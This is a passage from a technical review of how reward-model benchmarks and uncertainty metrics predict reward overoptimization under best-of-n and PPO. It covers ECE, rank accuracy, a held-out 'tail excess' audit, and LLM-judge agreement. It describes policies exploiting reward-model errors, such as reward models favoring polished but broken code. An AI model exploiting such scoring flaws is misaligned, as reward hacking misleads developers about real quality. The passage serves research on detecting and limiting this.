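| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Correlation between proxy and gold scores | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| ECE | 0.173 | 0.063 |

ECE was by far the worst predictor. But the experiment measures calibration against labels from the gold model, which always favor the response with the higher gold score, however small the gap. A proxy that reproduced the gold scores exactly would rank every pair correctly but assign only 73% confidence when the gap was one point. It would therefore have poor ECE despite perfect results after optimization. This problem would be smaller with human labels, which are split on close pairs, and ECE might do better.

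The correlations are also less certain than the reported margins imply. Wen and colleagues report margins of about ±0.02 for ECE, but they calculated these by resampling the test responses, which doesn't account for the choice of reward models. The 90 combinations all come from the same ten reward models. If the combinations were independent, the 95% interval for the best-of-n correlation with ECE would be about −0.04 to 0.36. With a sample of ten, it would be −0.51 to 0.72. The right interval probably lies between these two.

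The study didn't include error-detection AUROC or ensemble disagreement, the usual basis for an uncertainty penalty.

### Equal accuracy, different overoptimization

Wen and colleagues also worked out when accuracy alone would determine overoptimization. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise and that both are normally distributed. A fixed share d of any gain in the proxy score is then real. They relate d to accuracy a through an integral that they solve numerically, but the relationship has a simple closed form:

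d = sin²(180° · (a − 0.5)).

At 70% accuracy, 35% of the gain is real. The share rises to 65% at 80% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy.

Their best-of-n results departed from this curve. Gold scores hardly fell as n increased when the gold model was the reward model trained on unflipped labels. When the gold model was instead one trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold scores fell noticeably with nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. The errors therefore can't all have been independent normal noise.

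Accuracy was also most predictive for best-of-n when the test compared middling responses with poor ones, but for PPO when it compared good responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model's judgment of good responses matters more. The same may be true of uncertainty metrics, in which case an average over ordinary pairs would predict results after reinforcement learning poorly.

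Replacing RewardBench's original responses with ordinary, unoptimized samples from the policy did not consistently help. The correlation fell from 0.753 to 0.644 for best-of-n and rose from 0.610 to 0.648 for PPO.

The correlation for PPO also depended on the KL penalty. It was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05, and 0.63 with a coefficient of 0.10. However, in the main experiment, which used the same reward models and no penalty, the correlation was 0.61. This difference of 0.13 between two versions of the same condition makes the smaller differences in these tables hard to interpret.

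### Human votes after preference training

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge policies trained with different reward models. They had nine public reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response from a random rank became the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favor the preferred responses without a reinforcement learning loop. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

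The offline test used 16,038 human comparisons of responses from 20 language models. Besides accuracy, it included three metrics intended to capture uncertainty and overconfidence:

- separability, the share of pairs of language models that the reward model can tell apart with statistical confidence;
- confidence agreement, which measures how well those confident rankings match the human ones;
- the Brier score, the squared error of the reward model's ranking probabilities.

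The published scores for the nine reward models give the following correlations with the human votes. The intervals are approximate.

| Metric | Correlation with votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 |
| Separability | 0.40 | −0.36 to 0.84 |
| Confidence agreement | 0.12 | −0.59 to 0.73 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | −0.06 | −0.70 to 0.63 |

Frick and colleagues likewise conclude that accuracy was the best predictor. The intervals for the other metrics are so wide that those metrics could be useless or quite good predictors.

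These three metrics also differ from the calibration of individual judgments because they measure how well a reward model ranks whole language models. A reward model can rank the models correctly while making many mistakes on individual pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B tied for the best Brier score among the nine but had the lowest accuracy, 56.6%, and its policy finished near the bottom of the human ranking. Athene-RM-70B had the same Brier score and produced the best policy.

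On problems with checkable answers, Frick and colleagues found that AUROC correlated relatively well with the votes. This AUROC measures the reward model's accuracy, meaning how well its scores separate correct responses from incorrect ones. It doesn't measure whether a separate uncertainty estimate can identify the model's errors.

The amount of optimization was modest. DPO used a single set of responses from the starting policy, so the policy could not find and exploit new weaknesses in the reward model. Frick and colleagues note that developers who use methods with a greater risk of overoptimization may need other metrics. They propose several based on best-of-n curves, such as the final score at n = 32, but in their DPO experiment these were less predictive than accuracy.

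They also found that the lowest score across prompt categories often predicted the votes better than the average did. For accuracy, using the lowest score raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that the policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area, which is plausible. But they compared many metrics, categories and ways of combining them, so some strong correlations could be due to chance. If a study tested 20 independent metrics with no predictive value on nine reward models, there would be a 64% chance that at least one had a correlation stronger than 0.67 in either direction.

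### Best-of-n and PPO in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, and for most prompts a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on it and also used each one for best-of-16 selection on seven other benchmarks, such as GSM8K. The correlation between the models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and their average scores after best-of-16 selection was 0.87. The 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91 if the models were independent, but many were variants that Malik and colleagues had trained from a few base models and two preference datasets.

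Ties, the part of the benchmark closest to calibration, uses 102 questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have several equally good answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the differences among the correct answers. Ties had a lower correlation with best-of-16 results than most other parts of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the choice of downstream tasks, none of which directly tests this skill. Ties is only a partial test of calibration, because multiplying all the scores by ten would leave the result unchanged.

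They then ran PPO with 17 of the reward models and measured each resulting policy's average score on nine tasks. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, scored 54.1. The next table shows correlations calculated from their published scores, with approximate 95% intervals.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score and best-of-16 | Benchmark score and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 (0.77 to 0.97) | 0.72 (0.36 to 0.89) |
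| All except the worst | 16 | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.95) | 0.21 (−0.32 to 0.64) |
| Strong models that match the policy | 9 | 0.71 (0.09 to 0.93) | −0.26 (−0.79 to 0.49) |

The worst reward model was one of three that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on flipped preferences. It scored 6.1 on the benchmark, and PPO against it reduced the policy's score to 38.0. This one model accounts for most of the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result. Removing it hardly changes the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result.

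The nine strong models in the last row scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but their policies all ended up between 59.5 and 60.7. Benchmark scores could therefore identify very bad reward models but couldn't rank good ones.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did poorly with PPO. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, also had the best result under best-of-16, but its PPO policy reached only 54.5. It was based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy came from the Tulu family. The other two Llama-based reward models showed the same pattern. Two reward models with a matching base but different training prompts also did worse than the nine strong ones. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share the policy's lineage and be trained on similar prompts.

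Even a best-of-16 experiment would have predicted PPO results poorly. With the worst reward model excluded, the correlation between best-of-16 and PPO results is only 0.18. An uncertainty metric that predicts best-of-n results well could therefore still fail to predict the results of reinforcement learning.

For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training settings, so these results measure performance rather than overoptimization. A policy that peaked at 60 and then fell to 50 would rank above one that peaked at 58 and stayed there. The scores also don't show why the Llama-based reward models did badly. The policy may have exploited their errors, or it may have learned slowly.

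### Why the spread of scores matters

A policy can learn slowly even from an accurate reward model. Malik and colleagues report that *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that RLHF results depend on both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores across the policy's responses to the same prompt.

The optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives a simple way to see why. Let η = 1/β, so that a higher η means more optimization, and let q be the true reward. Differentiating the average true reward with respect to η gives

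dE[q]/dη = Cov(q, r) = ρ · s_q · s_r,

where ρ is the correlation between true reward and score over the current policy's responses, and s_q and s_r are their standard deviations. Accuracy is related to ρ, but the rate of improvement also depends on s_r.

Suppose that s_q is 1 and that one reward model has a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while another has a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1. At the same β, true reward initially rises at a rate of 0.18 with the first model and 0.60 with the second, so it rises faster with the less accurate model. Multiplying the first model's scores by five would reverse this. GRPO's usual normalization would also remove the difference in spread. A single multiplier can't correct the spread on every prompt if the scores are well spread on some prompts and nearly equal on others.

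The spread also depends on the policy. If a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, a reward model has little to distinguish, even if its scores vary widely on another policy's responses. A fixed benchmark therefore can't measure the spread for every policy.

This complicates any comparison that uses the same β for all reward models, because overconfident models have larger score differences, and those alone could produce a correlation between ECE and results after PPO.

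*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* criticizes accuracy more broadly, because the metric treats every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, even though errors affect training differently and some can even help. ECE and error-detection AUROC don't distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones either.

### Few models, a narrow range and a shared policy

An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r across n reward models comes from converting r to z = ½ · log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting back. For an observed correlation of 0.5, the interval is −0.25 to 0.87 with nine reward models and 0.03 to 0.79 with 17. A study would need about 30 reward models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a true correlation of 0.3.

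A narrow range of quality lowers correlations. If the spread of benchmark scores shrinks to a fraction k of its original size, and nothing else changes, a correlation of r becomes

k · r / √(1 − r² + k² · r²).

A correlation of 0.87 would fall to 0.40 if the spread of benchmark scores shrank to a quarter of its original size. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect. Accuracy predicted regret much less well among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among models of different sizes, possibly because the models in the first group were so alike.

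A narrow range of benchmark scores can't fully explain the PPO results in *RewardBench 2*. Among the 12 reward models that matched the policy, including the three with flipped preferences, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result was 0.88. The nine strong models had about 31% of the full group's spread in benchmark scores, so the range-restriction formula predicts a correlation of about 0.5 among them, but the actual value was −0.26. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship, whereas the PPO results seem to level off once a reward model is reasonably good.

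How researchers select reward models can also distort a correlation. Frick and colleagues chose popular models with high scores on the original RewardBench, and found that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with human votes. Developers may have tuned some of these models to the benchmark. But selecting models this way could produce a negative correlation even if the benchmark were useful across all reward models. A model with a mediocre score might be popular because it works well in practice, while a model with a very high score would be selected whether or not it works well.

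Using one policy for every reward model makes the comparison fairer, but the interval then covers only variation between reward models, not the effect of changing the policy. The Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* might have ranked highest if the policy had also been Llama-based, which could have changed the correlation substantially. Best-of-n experiments usually also use the same candidate responses for every reward model. If few of those responses happen to exploit an error the reward models share, all the reward models will look safer than they are.

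For uncertainty metrics, a study would also need to control for accuracy. A partial correlation removes its linear effect. If u is the correlation between the uncertainty metric and the outcome, v the correlation between the metric and accuracy, and w the correlation between accuracy and the outcome, the partial correlation is

(u − v · w) / √((1 − v²)(1 − w²)).

If v = 0.8 and w = 0.75, an uncertainty metric with a correlation of u = 0.6 would look useful, but its partial correlation would be zero, so it would add nothing to accuracy as a predictor. None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 described so far correlates calibration or error-detection scores with results after reinforcement learning across many reward models, with or without adjusting for accuracy. *RewardUQ* reports these scores but does not run reinforcement learning, while *RewardBench 2* runs reinforcement learning but reports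 neither ECE nor error-detection scores.

### Choosing what a benchmark should predict

A benchmark could avoid some of these problems by predicting overoptimization itself instead of the policy's final performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025) takes this approach, but warns that a benchmark that tracks one measure of overoptimization extremely well may be worse at predicting performance on other tasks.

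The two goals can conflict. If a reward model scores responses at random, for example, best-of-n returns a random response at every n, so true reward neither rises nor falls and the drop from its peak is zero. A benchmark designed only to predict that drop would have to rank this reward model above one that improved true reward by ten points and then lost one. The gap between proxy score and true reward would distinguish the random model, because it grows as the model's scores rise with n and true reward stays the same. However, that gap also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect best-of-n. A study of uncertainty metrics would therefore need to report the peak true reward and the later decline separately, and put the scores on a common scale before comparing gaps.

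## A held-out test aimed at the highest-scoring responses

A held-out metric computed only on the top-scored responses should predict reward hacking under best-of-n well. In an October 2026 preprint, Gui and colleagues tested this by measuring tail excess on one set of prompts and using it to predict reward hacking on another.

### The audit step by step

The data are candidate responses published by Frick and colleagues, 32 to each of about 500 prompts per task. The five tasks are competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instruction following (IFEval). Four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, wrote the responses, and each response has a label for correctness. Gui and colleagues used scores from 13 reward models, which gives 65 combinations of task and reward model, or cells. The audit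 of one cell works as follows:

1. Rank the 32 responses to each prompt by score.
2. Split the prompts into two halves with the same mix of language models.
3. On one half, take the share of correct responses among the top four, subtract the share among all 32, and average over prompts. This is the tail excess.
4. If it is negative, calculate the accuracy of best-of-n on the same half for eight values of n from 1 to 32, and cap n at the best of them. Otherwise leave n at 32.
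5. On the other half, measure how much accuracy the cap gains over best-of-32.
6. Swap the halves and repeat.

Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are correct. If three of the four highest-scoring responses are correct, the tail excess for that prompt is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If only one of the four is correct, it is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

The labels are attached to the responses, so one labeled pool works for every reward model. Here, about 82,000 labeled responses covered all 65 cells.

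### Results on 13 reward models

Tail excess was negative in six cells, all on the Python task. The table lists them with 95% intervals for the gain from the cap.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 32 | Held-out gain from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 | 0.059 (0.024 to 0.093) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 | 0.039 (0.001 to 0.078) |
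| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 (0.002 to 0.088) |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 (0.030 to 0.119) |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 | 0.171 (0.132 to 0.213) |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 | 0.165 (0.128 to 0.202) |

After a correction for testing many cells, the gains for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B were no longer statistically significant.

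Only Eurus clearly showed the usual rise and fall in true reward. In four of the cells, the best n was 1, so the cap amounted to not using the reward model at all. The reward models in those cells were the four that ranked an incorrect program above a correct one more than half the time. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the connection. With two responses to a prompt, selection matters only when one is correct and the other is not, so best-of-2 beats a single response exactly when rank accuracy on that prompt is above 50%.

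The cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.0085 (0.0019 to 0.0168) across all 65 cells and 0.092 (0.052 to 0.138) in the six cells with negative tail excess. Those six cells account for essentially all of the benefit, since six gains of 0.092 averaged over 65 cells come to 0.0085.

Gui and colleagues also tried soft best-of-n on all 32 responses, using ranks instead of scores. They tuned its strength on the same half of the labels they used to tune the cap. It gained 0.0068 overall and 0.092 in the six cells, so the cap was no better than soft best-of-n in those cells.

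As a check on the method, the audit was run on a crude rule that scores responses by length. Tail excess was negative on all five tasks, and the cap gave a significant gain on three.

The incorrect programs at the top of the Python rankings were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to parse, define the requested function and include a description of it. They were less likely to contain examples or assertions. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that the reward models favored professional-looking code over code that works.

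### Tail excess against ordinary rank accuracy

Two halves per cell gave 130 held-out tests. In nine of them, the 95% interval for the gain from a cap chosen on the other half was entirely above zero. Eight of the nine were on the Python task and one was on GPQA. The next table compares how well three measures predicted these nine cases. Average precision is higher when the nine cases are nearer the top of the list of warnings, and a random ordering would score about 0.07.

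| Predictor | AUROC (95% interval) | Average precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 (0.954 to 0.998) | 0.825 (0.449 to 0.973) |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 (0.927 to 0.995) | 0.747 (0.337 to 0.953) |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 (0.133 to 0.589) | 0.057 (0.026 to 0.117) |

Tail excess was an excellent predictor, but rank accuracy was nearly as good. Pairing each of the 9 positive cases with each of the 121 negative cases gives 1,089 pairs, of which tail excess misordered about 19 and rank accuracy about 30. The interval for the difference in AUROC runs from −0.003 to 0.042. Both measures correlated only weakly with the size of the gain (rank correlation of about 0.25).

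Much of the AUROC may come from separating code from everything else. A rule that flagged all the Python tests and nothing else would rank eight of the nine positives above 103 of the 121 negatives, giving an AUROC of 0.87. The 13 reward models also scored the same responses, so the nine positives are closer to one failing task than to nine independent failures.

The prediction was also fairly easy. A labeled pool of 32 responses already shows how best-of-n performs up to n = 32 on those prompts, so the audit only has to generalize to similar prompts answered by the same language models. A benchmark score also has to generalize to different responses. Rank accuracy had the same advantage as the audit here because it was computed from the same pools, and it might have done worse if measured on an unrelated preference dataset.

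Tail excess should have its greatest advantage when a reward model ranks most responses well but fails on the highest-scoring ones. This happened in the simulations by Gui and colleagues, but not in these 65 cells, where every reward model that failed at the top also had poor rank accuracy. So the comparison can't show whether tail excess would catch failures that rank accuracy misses. It does show that an ordinary held-out metric can predict best-of-n failures well when the failing reward models rank responses poorly enough.

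The spread of the top scores did badly, with an AUROC below 0.5 and an interval that includes 0.5. It was the only one of the three that used no labels, and unlabeled scores can't show whether the top responses are good or overrated.

### Hiding the question from the reward model

A second experiment by Gui and colleagues used larger pools. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 from GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer with and without the question, and nothing else changed.

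No reward model showed a clear decline on either benchmark when the question was included. The only clear decline without the question was for Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500, where accuracy under best-of-n peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by six percentage points at n = 256.

Removing the question also changed the format, so the reward model may not have failed because the question was missing. It normally receives a question from a user followed by an answer from an assistant, but in the answer-only condition it received the answer as if the user had written it. Gui and colleagues therefore added two conditions that kept the normal roles. One replaced the question with the words "[Question omitted]", and the other substituted a question from a different problem.

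| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Best n | Drop from best n to n = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 (−0.012 to 0.022) |
| Answer only, in the user's role | 58.1% | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 (0.032 to 0.088) |
| Question omitted, roles kept | 69.8% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 (−0.007 to 0.023) |
| Wrong question, roles kept | 61.3% | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 (−0.014 to 0.034) |

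When the roles were kept, hiding the question lowered rank accuracy by only four points and caused no clear decline under best-of-n. The missing question therefore can't explain the failure by itself, and the change of role probably contributed. In the answer-only condition, the top-scored answers were shorter than the rest and less likely to mark a final result, so the failure wasn't a simple preference for long answers either.

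Rank accuracy would have been a less reliable warning here. Tulu's rank accuracy was slightly lower on GSM8K without the question (56.9%) than on MATH-500 (58.1%), but there was no clear decline on GSM8K. One pair of conditions isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

### Agreement across prompts and within them

Rank accuracy is well suited to best-of-n because it compares responses to the same prompt. Validation metrics that pool responses to different prompts can make a scorer look more useful than it is. Landesberg (2026) measured this effect in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each. As the judge, GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and every response also had a reference score.

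The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses and at 0.27 within prompts. Best-of-4 selection with this judge achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The gap arises because some prompts get better responses than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The pooled correlation is therefore

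√(0.74 · 0.81) · r_between + √(0.26 · 0.19) · r_within,

where r_between is the correlation between the prompts' average scores. With r_within = 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. The other 0.41 reflects agreement about which prompts had good responses, which doesn't help to choose among responses to the same prompt.

Coarse scoring added to the problem. The judge gave only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare pairs directly, recovery (the share of the possible improvement achieved) rose from 21% to 61% in a best-of-2 test. But in smaller best-of-4 tests, comparing every pair directly did worse than scoring each response separately.

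A pooled metric can still rank judges correctly. Landesberg tested five language models as judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

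The pooled correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as their recovery, while the within-prompt correlation swaps two of them. Five judges are too few to show which metric ranks judges better. The pooled correlation is misleading mainly when used to estimate how much a given judge will help.

Recalibrating the judges' scores with an increasing function raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average. Recovery barely changed (−0.3 percentage points), as expected, because an increasing function can't reorder responses.

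Landesberg also tested whether uncertainty could identify the prompts where consulting the reference scores would most improve on the judge's choice. The judge gave a 95% interval with each score, and the width of these intervals had a correlation of 0.26 (0.15 to 0.36) with this improvement. The gap between the judge's two highest scores had a correlation of 0.01. The intervals were useful even though they were badly calibrated, containing the reference score only 74% of the time.

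Interval width would also have looked poor as an error detector. Its correlation with whether the judge chose wrongly was only 0.08, but its correlation with the size of the loss from a wrong choice was 0.34. Error-detection AUROC weights all errors equally, so it would have missed most of this value. On mathematics problems from Frick and colleagues' data, the correlation between interval width and the available improvement fell to 0.13.

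These results come from general language models acting as judges, and choosing among four responses puts little optimization pressure on their scores. The results are evidence about whether a score is useful for selection, but not about how it fails at large n.

### Choosing n with and without labels

The cap in the audit is one way to choose n from labeled data. Khalaf and colleagues propose another, called HedgeTune, which looks for the point where the derivative of expected true reward with respect to n is zero:

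∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

Q(u) is again the mean true reward at score quantile u. The factor 1 + n · log u is negative below the quantile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 16, this quantile is the 94th percentile. The condition holds when the weighted true reward above the quantile exactly offsets the weighted true reward below it. If the responses above it are better than that, a larger n will increase the mean true reward.

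For soft best-of-n, the condition is that the true reward and the score quantile have zero covariance among the selected responses. The developer should therefore strengthen the selection until higher-scoring responses among those selected no longer tend to have higher true rewards.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this method on 44-million-parameter reward models trained the same way as Coste and colleagues' proxies, with up to 80,000 comparisons. Where best-of-n overoptimized, the method found the n at which the gold score peaked. Some reward models' scores conflicted with the gold scores throughout, and for those the best setting was to ignore the reward model's score and return an ordinary response. Since true reward can have more than one peak, a zero derivative doesn't guarantee the best n overall. Comparing several values of n directly, as the audit does, avoids that problem for n up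 to the size of the pool.

Both methods need true-reward labels. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. That would work only to the extent that the more expensive model doesn't make the same errors as the cheaper one.

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. They assume that the scores of correct and incorrect responses to a problem follow two normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the highest-scoring incorrect response catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

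n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With means one point apart, n* is about 260 for standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, and less than 2 for standard deviations of 1 and 2. This roughly approximates the crossing point but does not give the best n.

The rule estimates the two distributions by fitting a mixture of two normal curves to the unlabeled scores, and it assumes that the curve with the higher mean belongs to the correct responses. That assumption is doubtful in failing cells, where a warning matters most. In four of the six failing Python cells, incorrect programs usually outscored correct ones, so the rule could easily swap the two groups. The two curves might also reflect some other difference, such as answer length.

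### What the audit leaves untested

The audit suits tasks with automatic checkers. For open-ended writing, people would have to judge the responses, and noise in their judgments could hide a small negative tail excess. Eurus's tail excess changed from −0.014 to +0.003 when Gui and colleagues used the top eight responses instead of the top four.

Passing the test with a pool of 32 responses also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will hold up at larger n. Some reward models in the 59 cells without negative tail excess might still fail at n = 100 or n = 1,000. In the example with n* of about 260, a pool of 32 would probably not reveal the problem.

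The comparison didn't include ensemble disagreement, expected calibration error on preference pairs, or error-detection AUROC, so it provides a design for testing whether those metrics predict overoptimization but no results for them. Adding them for best-of-n would take little extra work, since the responses and labels already exist and each ensemble or Bayesian reward model would only have to rescore the pool.

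Neither Gui and colleagues nor Landesberg trained a policy with reinforcement learning.

### Fresh labels for reinforcement learning

The policy stays the same under best-of-n, so one labeled pool of responses covers every n up to the pool's size. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and therefore the responses that receive high scores.

In the Python results, the sign of Eurus's tail excess depended on which language model wrote the programs. It was +0.130 for Llama-3-8B and −0.127 for Claude 3 Haiku. From its best n to n = 32, accuracy fell by 0.011 on Llama-3-8B's programs and by 0.178 on Claude 3 Haiku's. In the other five failing cells, tail excess was also positive for some language models and negative for others. A reward model that passes the audit on the starting policy's responses could therefore fail it on the trained policy's.

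A developer could label one large pool of responses at the start and reweight it to imitate the trained policy, but this works only while the two policies are close. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under that policy as under the starting one. The original pool would need tens of thousands of responses per prompt to contain even a few like it.

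An audit for reinforcement learning would instead have to sample and label responses from the current policy at intervals during training. A natural measure is the covariance between true reward and score over those responses. For the optimal policy, this equals the rate at which true reward changes with further optimization, so a negative value is a reason to stop. The developer should compute the covariance within prompts, for the reason Landesberg's results illustrate. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.1 from zero takes roughly 400 labeled responses, so ten checks would need about 4,000. Training may not follow the optimal path, so the developer should also track the average true reward from one check to the next.

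If the developer uses these labels to decide when to stop, they need a separate set to measure the final policy, just as the best-of-n audit uses half the prompts to choose the cap and the other half to test it.

Some training methods already collect labels repeatedly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes reward-model training as a recurring step in online and iterative RLHF. But these labels are meant to improve the reward model, and the way an algorithm chooses them can make them unsuitable for an audit. In one baseline from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), each round samples up to 200 new trajectories, or sequences of actions, from the current policy and requests labels for the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. This is a reasonable way to find informative comparisons, but it misses errors that all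 the models share. An audit should choose responses at random or by their score, so that confident errors can be labeled too.
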